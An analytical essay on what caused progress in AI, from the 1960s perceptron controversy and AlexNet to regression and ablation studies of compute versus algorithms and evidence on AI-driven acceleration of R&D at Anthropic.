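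Rosenblatt carried on until he died. His last big project was Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. But he never got the money to build on the scale he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, one of the two Navy officials, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out.

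The claim that the book drove these researchers out therefore fails a hoop test, at least for Widrow and SRI, because they left before it was published. Its arguments could still have put off researchers and funders long before publication, since Minsky and Papert spent several years on the book and Olazaran found that many of their arguments were well known by the mid-1960s.

A comparison between countries is also evidence against the book as the main cause. Researchers in Europe and Japan could read it too, but Olazaran found that neural network research stayed relatively strong in Europe during the 1970s, and Japan had researchers such as Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari. The comparison is imperfect because the Europeans were mostly trying to understand brains and had less reason to care whether their networks made useful machines. Still, the main cause of the severe decline in American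 research was probably specific to the United States.

Money explains SRI's departure well. It explains Widrow's less well, because he had found more rewarding work, and Rosenblatt stayed even though he lost most of his support. Funding was also tightening for reasons unrelated to perceptrons. The growth of American science budgets slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have a direct military use. At a memorial for Rosenblatt in 1971, the head of his division at Cornell called him a victim of that amendment.

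But funders also have opinions about ideas. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI, and the Navy doubted that large perceptrons would be useful. Denicoff's former colleague Marshall Yovits said that a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. If officials withheld money partly because of Minsky's arguments, then those arguments and the lack of funding are steps in one causal chain rather than rival explanations. Denicoff also told Olazaran that it was "too easy an answer" to assume Rosenblatt would have made more progress with more money.

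In the 1980s the order was different, at least at DARPA (formerly ARPA), where funding came after the idea. Backpropagation, which can train the extra layer, became popular in 1986. In the summer of 1987 a DARPA official asked five advisers to plan a neural network programme.

### How the official history formed

In 1981 Minsky told the New Yorker that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, and that *Perceptrons*, his book with Papert, "put a stop to those". In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) mocked the standard account as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, in which one sister wants DARPA's money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other. He argued that the book had shown much less than people thought it proved. Both men had firsthand knowledge of the events, but they had more reason to take credit for stopping perceptron research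 in 1981 than in 1988, when neural networks were back in fashion.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that the official version, in which the book *Perceptrons* proved neural networks hopeless, came from the rise of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI was a young field with large grants, and it benefited from the belief that its main rival had failed. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, listed the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. Triple Ampersand (2020) contrasts this "official-history mode" with the "research-area mode", in which specialists continue to disagree about what the results mean. The official version probably lasted because it also suited neural-network researchers, who could blame the book for their defeat.

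Olazaran follows sociologists who hold that a theory's technical superiority is the result of winning a controversy, and so can't be the reason it won. This approach helps guard against hindsight, but it also excludes the simple explanation that neural networks of the 1960s didn't work very well, even though his own interviews contain plenty of evidence for it.

### Mapping the rivalry by citations

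Citation data can supplement in-depth interviews about a single episode by covering decades of research. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) maps the 100 authors cited most by the 27,656 publications mentioning artificial intelligence that a search of Web of Science, an academic database, found. The map links any two authors who regularly appeared in the same reference lists. An algorithm that looks for closely linked groups split the map in two, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other neural network researchers on one side and Minsky, Newell and Simon on the other.

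Cardon and colleagues traced the rivalry over time by collecting 65,522 publications on symbolic methods and 106,278 on neural networks, and comparing the works that each collection cited. The symbolic side was ahead from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, which fits the funding explanation. From 1964, five years before *Perceptrons* was published, until 1974, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the money that ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research, according to figures they take from the sociologist James Fleck.

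A link on the map shows only that other people cited two authors together, not that the two agreed or that either had read the other. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle were among symbolic AI's fiercest critics, but they are on the symbolic side of the map, presumably because papers about symbolic AI kept citing them.

The choice of search terms also affects the map, which includes only publications that mention "artificial intelligence". Many neural network researchers of the 1970s had retreated into neuroscience and psychology, where they had little reason to use the phrase. The chart over time also seems to place each cited work in the year it appeared. If so, the lead it gives neural networks before 1960 may partly reflect how often recent papers cite Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model of a neuron. Citation maps are good at showing that two camps existed and roughly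 when each was ahead, but we still need the interviews and budgets to explain why.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The standard computer of the twentieth century carried out instructions one at a time, which suited symbolic programs much better than neural networks, whose calculations can mostly run at the same time. On this account, symbolic AI had an advantage that had little to do with either camp's arguments.

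The cost of computing put neural networks at an enormous disadvantage in the 1960s. Olazaran quotes a 1987 estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that this cost had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, a calculation that cost $1,000 in 1986 would have cost $10 million in 1966. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, argues that neural networks built twenty years early would probably have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

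The high price of hardware explains well why neural networks weren't useful in the 1960s, but it explains less well why nobody had yet made backpropagation work. The demonstrations that later made the method popular included very small ones, such as the two-input problem that a simple perceptron can't solve. A large computer of the 1960s could have trained a network to solve that problem in minutes.

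People who cite the hardware lottery often forget the second half of Hooker's definition, which is that the winning idea did not win because it was better than its rivals. To show this, we need to know how the rivals would have done on machines that suited them, and usually nobody built those machines. Neural networks are the best case for her argument because they lost on one kind of hardware and later won on another. Today cause and effect are harder to separate. According to a post on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, modern chips are so good at the matrix multiplications in neural networks that a very different idea is unlikely to succeed. But chip designers made them that way because customers were already buying chips to run neural networks.

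### Three explanations for AlexNet

AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is a cleaner test because its graphics chips came from the games industry. An anonymous computer vision researcher described to Cardon and colleagues the reaction when Alex Krizhevsky presented it. He said that Hinton had locked Krizhevsky in a room until the network worked, and that Krizhevsky didn't understand the audience's questions. He remembered error rates of 17 per cent for AlexNet and about 27 for the others, which is close to the official gap between 15.3 and 26.2. He also said the network had 100 million parameters, when it had 60 million.

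This witness credited Krizhevsky's skill in getting the chips to work together, without which "it wouldn't have worked". He also recalled Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, asking LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones LeCun had built in the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. His answer gives the old algorithm a lot of credit, but if he was right, the algorithm can't explain why the breakthrough came in 2012.

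The case for crediting the dataset is that ImageNet gave Krizhevsky 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, far more than earlier researchers had. If the algorithm, chips and data were all indispensable, each gets a Shapley value of one third, which is fair but not very informative. To explain why Krizhevsky's result came when it did, it is more useful to ask which of the three arrived last.

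| Ingredient | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| Nvidia's software for general computing on its graphics chips | 2007 |
| The ImageNet contest | 2010 |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | July 2012 |

Krizhevsky and his co-authors reported that their network overfitted substantially without dropout, meaning that it learned the training images too specifically to do well on new ones. Hinton's group had published dropout only that summer, so although the algorithm was mostly old, this part of it was newer than the rest of the system. Without the last row, we would conclude that the dataset determined the date and that researchers needed about two years to exploit it.

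In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland, rivals of the Toronto group, won a contest in recognising traffic signs. They used convolutional networks on graphics chips, but not ImageNet, and their win didn't persuade the rest of the computer vision field to adopt the approach. ImageNet may have mattered as much for persuading people as for training the Toronto group's network, because the leading vision groups had already spent two years competing on it.

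Google made substantial progress without graphics chips. In June 2012 its researchers reported training a network with a billion connections on 1,000 ordinary machines, and the network clearly beat earlier results on a larger version of ImageNet. A year later a team at Stanford trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips. Graphics chips were therefore a but-for cause for two students and a professor in Toronto, though Google could have managed without them. If the games industry had never produced such chips, the breakthrough might have come a little later, from a company with a data centre.

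### Did it take a large firm?

Companies have since taken over building large models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose much less, from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put industry's share of notable models at nearly 90 per cent for 2024, though universities still produced more of the most cited papers.

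These figures show who did the work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) partly answers whether anyone else could have done it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants strict limits on AI development. He wanted to know whether restricting chips would also hold back new methods. He listed 36 innovations behind two strong open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how much computation the original paper's experiments used and the speed of their hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations a second.

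| Innovation | Main institution | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, for splitting words into fragments | University of Edinburgh | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Google | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, for keeping a model's internal numbers in range | University of Edinburgh | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, for spreading training over many chips | Microsoft | Negligible | 50,000 |
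| FlashAttention, for computing attention faster | Stanford University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

Barnett then imagined two strict limits. One capped total operations at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The other capped hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 8,000 TFLOP/s. Under either cap, researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations. The transformer needed about 1 per cent of the permitted hardware speed. ZeRO's experiments took very few operations in total, but they would have exceeded the hardware cap because researchers need many chips to test a method for coordinating many chips.

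Many important methods may have needed a large firm even though they didn't need its computers. A good university department could have afforded the one eight-chip machine that Google's researchers used for the transformer. But Google also had a group of people working on translation with the time to try something odd, and Barnett's figures can't measure how much that mattered.

Barnett's list also includes only ideas that worked. Suppose 100 ideas look promising in small tests and only ten of them still help in a very large model. A lab with eight chips could invent all ten, but it couldn't tell them from the other ninety. Barnett acknowledges that his figures omit most failed experiments, the earlier research behind each paper, and much of the later work of checking whether an idea holds up at scale. Large firms have probably mattered most in that checking. But researchers under a cap would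 have used their computing more carefully, so Barnett's method may overstate how many innovations the caps would have prevented.

The catalogue also misses anything OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret, and the methods developers use to turn a trained language model into an assistant. Five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, which he thinks is partly because developers prefer to cite their own work. Among the experiments that used more than negligible computing, the number of operations per experiment rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a university that could have kept up in 2017 won't be able to.

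### Why then, and why there?

Money, chips and data were available to many laboratories, but only one produced AlexNet. Critics of structural history usually object that it can explain why something like AlexNet appeared but rarely why it appeared in Toronto in 2012. The objection applies equally to accounts that treat an ideology, rather than budgets and chips, as the cause.

Some structural causes, such as SRI's loss of funding in 1966, can be tied to a specific time and place. Another is the small programme on neural networks under Hinton that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded from 2004, when few other funders were interested. This funding helps to explain why so much of the revival came from Toronto and Montreal. It doesn't explain why Krizhevsky wrote the winning code, but his brilliance isn't a much better explanation, since there were brilliant programmers in 1995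 as well.

Structural evidence is better for estimating a range of dates. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, so AlexNet could hardly have won it earlier. By 2012 both the Swiss group and Google were close enough that somebody would probably have produced a similar result within two or three years. If this guess is roughly right, nobody in Toronto can have brought the result forward by more than that.

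The Toronto group's 2012 ImageNet win had effects beyond how quickly deep learning spread. Google bought the three researchers' small company in 2013, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, left Google for OpenAI at the end of 2015. If the Swiss group had won the contest a year later instead, deep learning might have spread at nearly the same speed, but OpenAI would probably have had to find another chief scientist.

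## Statistical estimates of what firms, ideas and computing power contributed

Max Weber thought historians would need a long run of similar cases to put a number on a cause. Language models come closer to that than most things historians study. Developers have released hundreds of them, often with a published size, amount of training text and test score, so statisticians can look for patterns across the whole set. The percentages they estimate depend on assumptions about why some developers built bigger models than others, even though they look much more precise than anything in a memoir.

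### Inferring better methods from old test scores

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement since 2012 came from better methods and how much from bigger models and more data. They used the loss, or prediction error, of about 230 models tested on the same few collections of text. Nobody had recorded how good each model's methods were, so they inferred this from publication dates.

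They started from a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods made each parameter and each word of text more effective at a steady rate every year. If the rate for text were 40 per cent a year, for example, a model from 2015 would need about twice as much text as a similar model from 2017 to do equally well. They looked for the rates that best fitted the results and tried about 90 versions of the equation.

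"Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Its preferred model gave 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The study is better known for a much larger estimate, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that better methods had done as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and said they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. The estimate is also very sensitive to the halving time. Nine years of halving every 7.5 months gives about 22,000, but halving every 8.4 months gives about 7,000. The ends of the confidence interval for the halving time give about 190 and 17 million.

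Ho and colleagues attributed even more of the progress to compute than to methods. Developers' compute budgets had grown about a million-fold over the same period. They estimated that scale accounted for 59 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, and for 93 per cent of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-3. They put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match its benefit, at about 7, with a plausible range of 3 to 46.

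Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers don't choose the size of their models at random. A lab usually tries a method in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on it. But Ho and colleagues treated all labs in a given year as if their methods were equally good. If labs with better methods also tend to use more data, this approach attributes to data some of the gains that came from methods, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If those labs use less data because they can stay ahead without it, the approach overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent in one case of underestimation and 93 per cent in one case of overestimation.

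Whitfill gives one reason to suspect that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. In experiments that hold the method fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, so doubling the training text removes about 23 per cent of the loss that more text can remove. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, which implies a reduction of less than 3 per cent. They measured progress by how much extra data would have brought the same improvement, so if they underestimated how much data helps, they would have overestimated each year's progress. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that they overstated the rate about ninefold.

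That correction is probably too large. It would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold if applied to the whole rate, but OpenAI researchers had found that a transformer matched an older design on one translation test with 61 times less compute. Whitfill also says that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 22,000-fold figure still looks much too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains found in direct experiments are smaller by a factor of at least 290.

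Two other estimates are close to the eight-month halving time, but the three are of different quantities and could be similar by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month estimate beside Dario Amodei's figure of fourfold progress a year, which means halving every six months, and a 2025 estimate of threefold a year, or about seven and a half months. Amodei said he was guessing, and the 2025 estimate came from the falling price of using models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

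The contributions of methods and compute also cannot be fully separated. A literature survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that some methods help models of any size, while others do little or even harm until a developer has a great deal of compute. When a method is useless without a large cluster of chips, the gain depends on both, and a statistician has to choose a rule for dividing it between them.

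### 809 models and one equation

Because Ho and colleagues gave every lab the same methods, they couldn't estimate what any one firm contributed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to do this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and physics, and adjusted them so that guessing would score zero. They then fitted this equation:

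Y = β₀ + βc·log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | The model's score, expressed as log-odds |
| β₀ | A constant that sets the overall level |
| βc·log(compute) | The benefit of training compute, where βc is the amount that ten times the compute adds |
| Period effect | The advantage of models from a later period over those from the first year, for the same compute and developer |
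| Developer effect | The average advantage of one developer's models over those of small developers, for the same compute and period |
| Residual | The part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain |

The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the score divided by its shortfall from 100 per cent. They are useful because a score can't rise above 100 per cent, so a fixed number of percentage points can't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Mertens and colleagues estimated βc, the amount that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds, at 0.79. Adding 0.79 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A score of 50 per cent, which has odds of 1 to 1, would rise to 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 69 per cent. A score of 90 per cent would rise only to about 95 per cent.

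The other effects are easier to compare if we convert them into compute as well:

equivalent factor of compute = 10^(effect ÷ βc)

The effect for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, was 0.692, and 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) is about 7.5, so a developer in the first year would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. Mertens and colleagues call this shared progress because it represents improvements that spread across the field. All of the estimated progress came between the first and middle periods, since the effect for the middle period was already 0.702.

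The developer effects are much larger for some firms than for others. The ranges below follow from the published standard errors if we treat βc as exact.

| Developer | Compute factor compared with small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

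Nvidia and Microsoft seem to have had better methods than a small developer, the "secret sauce" in the study's title. The data can't rule out that the methods of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two firms that prompt most of the arguments about credit, were no better than a small developer's. The result for Musk's xAI is equally uncertain.

Models from the same firm also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. After removing the average effect of each of ten major developers, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. This figure pools all ten firms, so it describes a typical spread within a firm, not the spread at any particular one. Some of the spread probably reflects errors in the compute figures as well as real differences in training.

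### Why compute explains a third of one thing and most of another

Mertens and colleagues had to account for overlap between the factors when estimating how much each one explains. Large developers tend to train large models, so a model's developer partly predicts its compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute alone explains 40 per cent of the differences in scores, the identity of the developer alone explains 30 per cent, and the two together explain 50 per cent. If we count compute first, it is credited with 40 per cent and the developer with the remaining 10. If we count the developer first, it is credited with 30 per cent and compute with the remaining 20.

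The Shapley split of a regression averages over the possible orders of adding the variables, just as the Shapley value does for labs. In this example, compute gets 30 and the developers get 20, for a total of 50, but we can't tell from the averaging whether compute or the developers produced the overlapping part.

Compute explained 32 per cent of the differences in scores across all 809 models, and 45 per cent among 122 models from major developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects accounted for 14 to 34 per cent, shared progress for 3 to 10 per cent, and the residual for 32 to 47 per cent. Yet Mertens and colleagues also concluded that compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

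The two results involve different comparisons. Two models picked at random might differ tenfold in compute, which is worth 0.79 in log-odds. The 41-fold spread among models from the same developers is worth about 1.3, so it can easily outweigh the benefit of compute. But the best models from the beginning and end of the period differed far more in compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute by Mertens and colleagues' estimate, scored 84.6 per cent.

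| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Residual | −1.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The negative residual means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than other OpenAI models, and Llama 2 70B did better for its compute than other Meta models.

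The range of 80 to 90 per cent is less meaningful than it sounds, because it refers to the level of a model's score, and compute may explain much less of the difference between two models' scores. Mertens and colleagues put compute's share at 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. Their published coefficients reproduce both figures if we start counting at about 10¹⁸ operations, presumably the compute of the smallest model in the data. Starting at 10²² would lower compute's share to about 52 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 81 per cent for GPT-4.5.

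The change in log-odds depends on βc, though not on a starting point. βc was only 0.47 among the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute. With that value, compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and shared progress is about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The estimates for this half are noisy because it has only 61 models, but it is more relevant to the frontier than hundreds of small models are.

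### Is a developer effect the developer's own work?

A large developer effect could mean that a firm has unusually good researchers, or that it used another developer's model to train its own. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. Mertens and colleagues count only the student's training compute and include the use of teacher models in the developer effect. Microsoft trained phi-1, one of its small models, partly on textbooks and exercises that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated. If this kind of material explains much of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage, some of the credit belongs to OpenAI.

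The same accounting affects the study's most striking example of efficiency. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B allowed a major developer to reach a score of 15 per cent with 50 times less compute than at the start. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model, which it had trained on 8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and then training the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The study's compute figure matches this last stage. Training the original took about 300 times as much. It would be unfair to attribute all of that compute to Minitron, because the original can be used to train many smaller models, but doing so would eliminate the 50-fold saving.

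Compute figures for closed models are even less reliable, because firms such as OpenAI no longer publish them. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 points, and the difference moves to the residual. They repeated the analysis without the 16 models and reported that scale was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

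The repeat analysis overstates the training compute of its best model, DeepSeek-V3, which it puts at about 10²⁵·⁸ operations. That figure matches a calculation using all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion for each token, so its real training compute was about 18 times lower. If we correct this and keep βc the same, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3. (The study's table gives a total of 2.5 points for this comparison, but the scores imply 1.8.) Correcting every model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would also change βc, so only a new regression could show how much of the main result holds. The error also makes DeepSeek, a firm well known for efficient training, look less efficient than it was.

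The 809 models are also not independent trials. On the leaderboard, 770 models were versions of only 211 base models, and many differed only in some further training.

Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular kind of test. When Mertens and colleagues used difficult mathematics problems instead of MMLU-Pro, shared progress rose to 11-fold, and the spread among models from the same developers rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute's share of the score at the frontier fell slightly, from 75 to 73 per cent, whereas it had risen on MMLU-Pro.

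The data end in March 2025, just as developers were turning to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute used while answering. With the ten included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The frontier models of 2026 are mostly reasoning models, so the study's estimate for the frontier may already be out of date.

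Above all, firms decide how much compute to use. OpenAI raised the money for GPT-4.5, obtained the chips and took the risk that a larger model would not be worth the cost. The regression counts all of this as compute, and the developer effect covers only what the firm did with the chips. A firm whose only major contribution was persuading investors to pay for a huge model would have a developer effect of zero. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that a developer needs a great deal of compute to lead the field, but we can't tell from them whether somebody else would have bought it if OpenAI had not.

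### How much progress is due to AI itself

Some developers now give part of the credit to their own models, which write code and help run experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* conceded that public benchmarks can't show whether AI is speeding up AI development, and offered evidence from inside the company. Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had not separated the contribution of its models from those of compute, data and human researchers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the piece a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster with AI rather than a system improving itself.

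In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of its research and development work AI does. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's model, then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI was doing, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work was at this level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none was at level 5.

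The index measures who does the work, not how much difference Claude makes. If people would have done the same tasks just as quickly, Claude could lead 26 per cent of them without speeding up research. Claude could also lead only a small share of tasks and speed up research greatly, if those tasks had been delaying everything else. The rise since February may exaggerate the change in what Claude can do, because more than 90 per cent of the work is now at level 3 or above, and a slightly better model could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4. Claude also produces the ratings, and it may overrate or underrate its own contribution.

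A more direct test is whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and whether AI is the reason. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company tests for by looking for a sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's pace from August to October 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

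The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding, that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 per cent, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

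In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had reported a much larger effect, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company's pace might only have doubled. If 55 per cent of the time between advances goes on work that AI can speed up, and the rest on waiting for training runs and other fixed delays, doing that work 12 times as fast would cut the total time by about half. Similarly, NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that engineers were submitting five times as many code changes as six months earlier, but that the researchers who counted them warned that more code is not necessarily better.

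The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a figure published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised in benchmarks than its rivals'. The tasks in the index are also easy to check, so progress on them may overstate progress on messier work.

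Attributing 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI is harder still. Even with faster growth in compute ruled out, there are possible causes other than AI assistance, including new ideas, better data and more staff. NDTV reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year, but this would help to explain an acceleration only if the company had previously been growing more slowly. METR reviewed staffing data, but outsiders can't check how much weight the data deserved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The 80 per cent figure is a judgement by people who saw that evidence, and METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

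In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's central estimates fall just short of a doubling due to AI. If Anthropic now makes two years of its earlier progress in one year, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra year, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. The same calculation gives about 1.3 times for the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers.

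## Experiments that remove one innovation at a time

A researcher with a few graphics chips can train a small language model twice, once with a particular innovation and once without it. This is called an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to measure what the system loses. In the statistical studies, better methods may go together with bigger budgets, but an ablation avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which models get which method. Nobody can run the same test on a company's history, for example by repeating Anthropic's last year without Claude to see how much slower it would have been.

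The usual measure of the result is again the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with method A and compute C performs as well as one trained with method A′ and compute C/f, the gain from switching to A′ is f. The gain can vary with C, so a single figure holds only at a particular compute budget or level of performance.

### What each component was worth

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published results. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters (GPT-3 had nearly 50,000 times as many). They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss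 that every version reached.

| What they changed | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function applied to signals inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| How the model keeps track of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| How the learning rate changes during training | Several schedules | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 |
| When the model rescales its internal numbers | After each step | Before each step | 1.87 |
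| Rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether such gains multiply, as researchers often assume, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one. They built a "retro" transformer, close to Google's 2017 original, by reversing the first four changes at once. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 3.55-fold improvement, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. When they included the step from an LSTM to the retro transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

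Their explanation is that components suit one another. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, helps transformers, but the builders of the best LSTMs mostly used other optimizers.

In terms of the Shapley value, an ablation measures what a component adds when it joins last. Averaging over every order for four components requires training all 16 combinations of old and new, and Gundlach and colleagues trained only some of them. The size of the interaction is also uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of several sizes, whereas comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. By the second method, the four changes interact much less, since 2.7 is closer to 3.55, but the shortfall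 for the whole step from the LSTM is larger.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of eight sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 11.2 million for LSTMs. For each design they fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A/C^α

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

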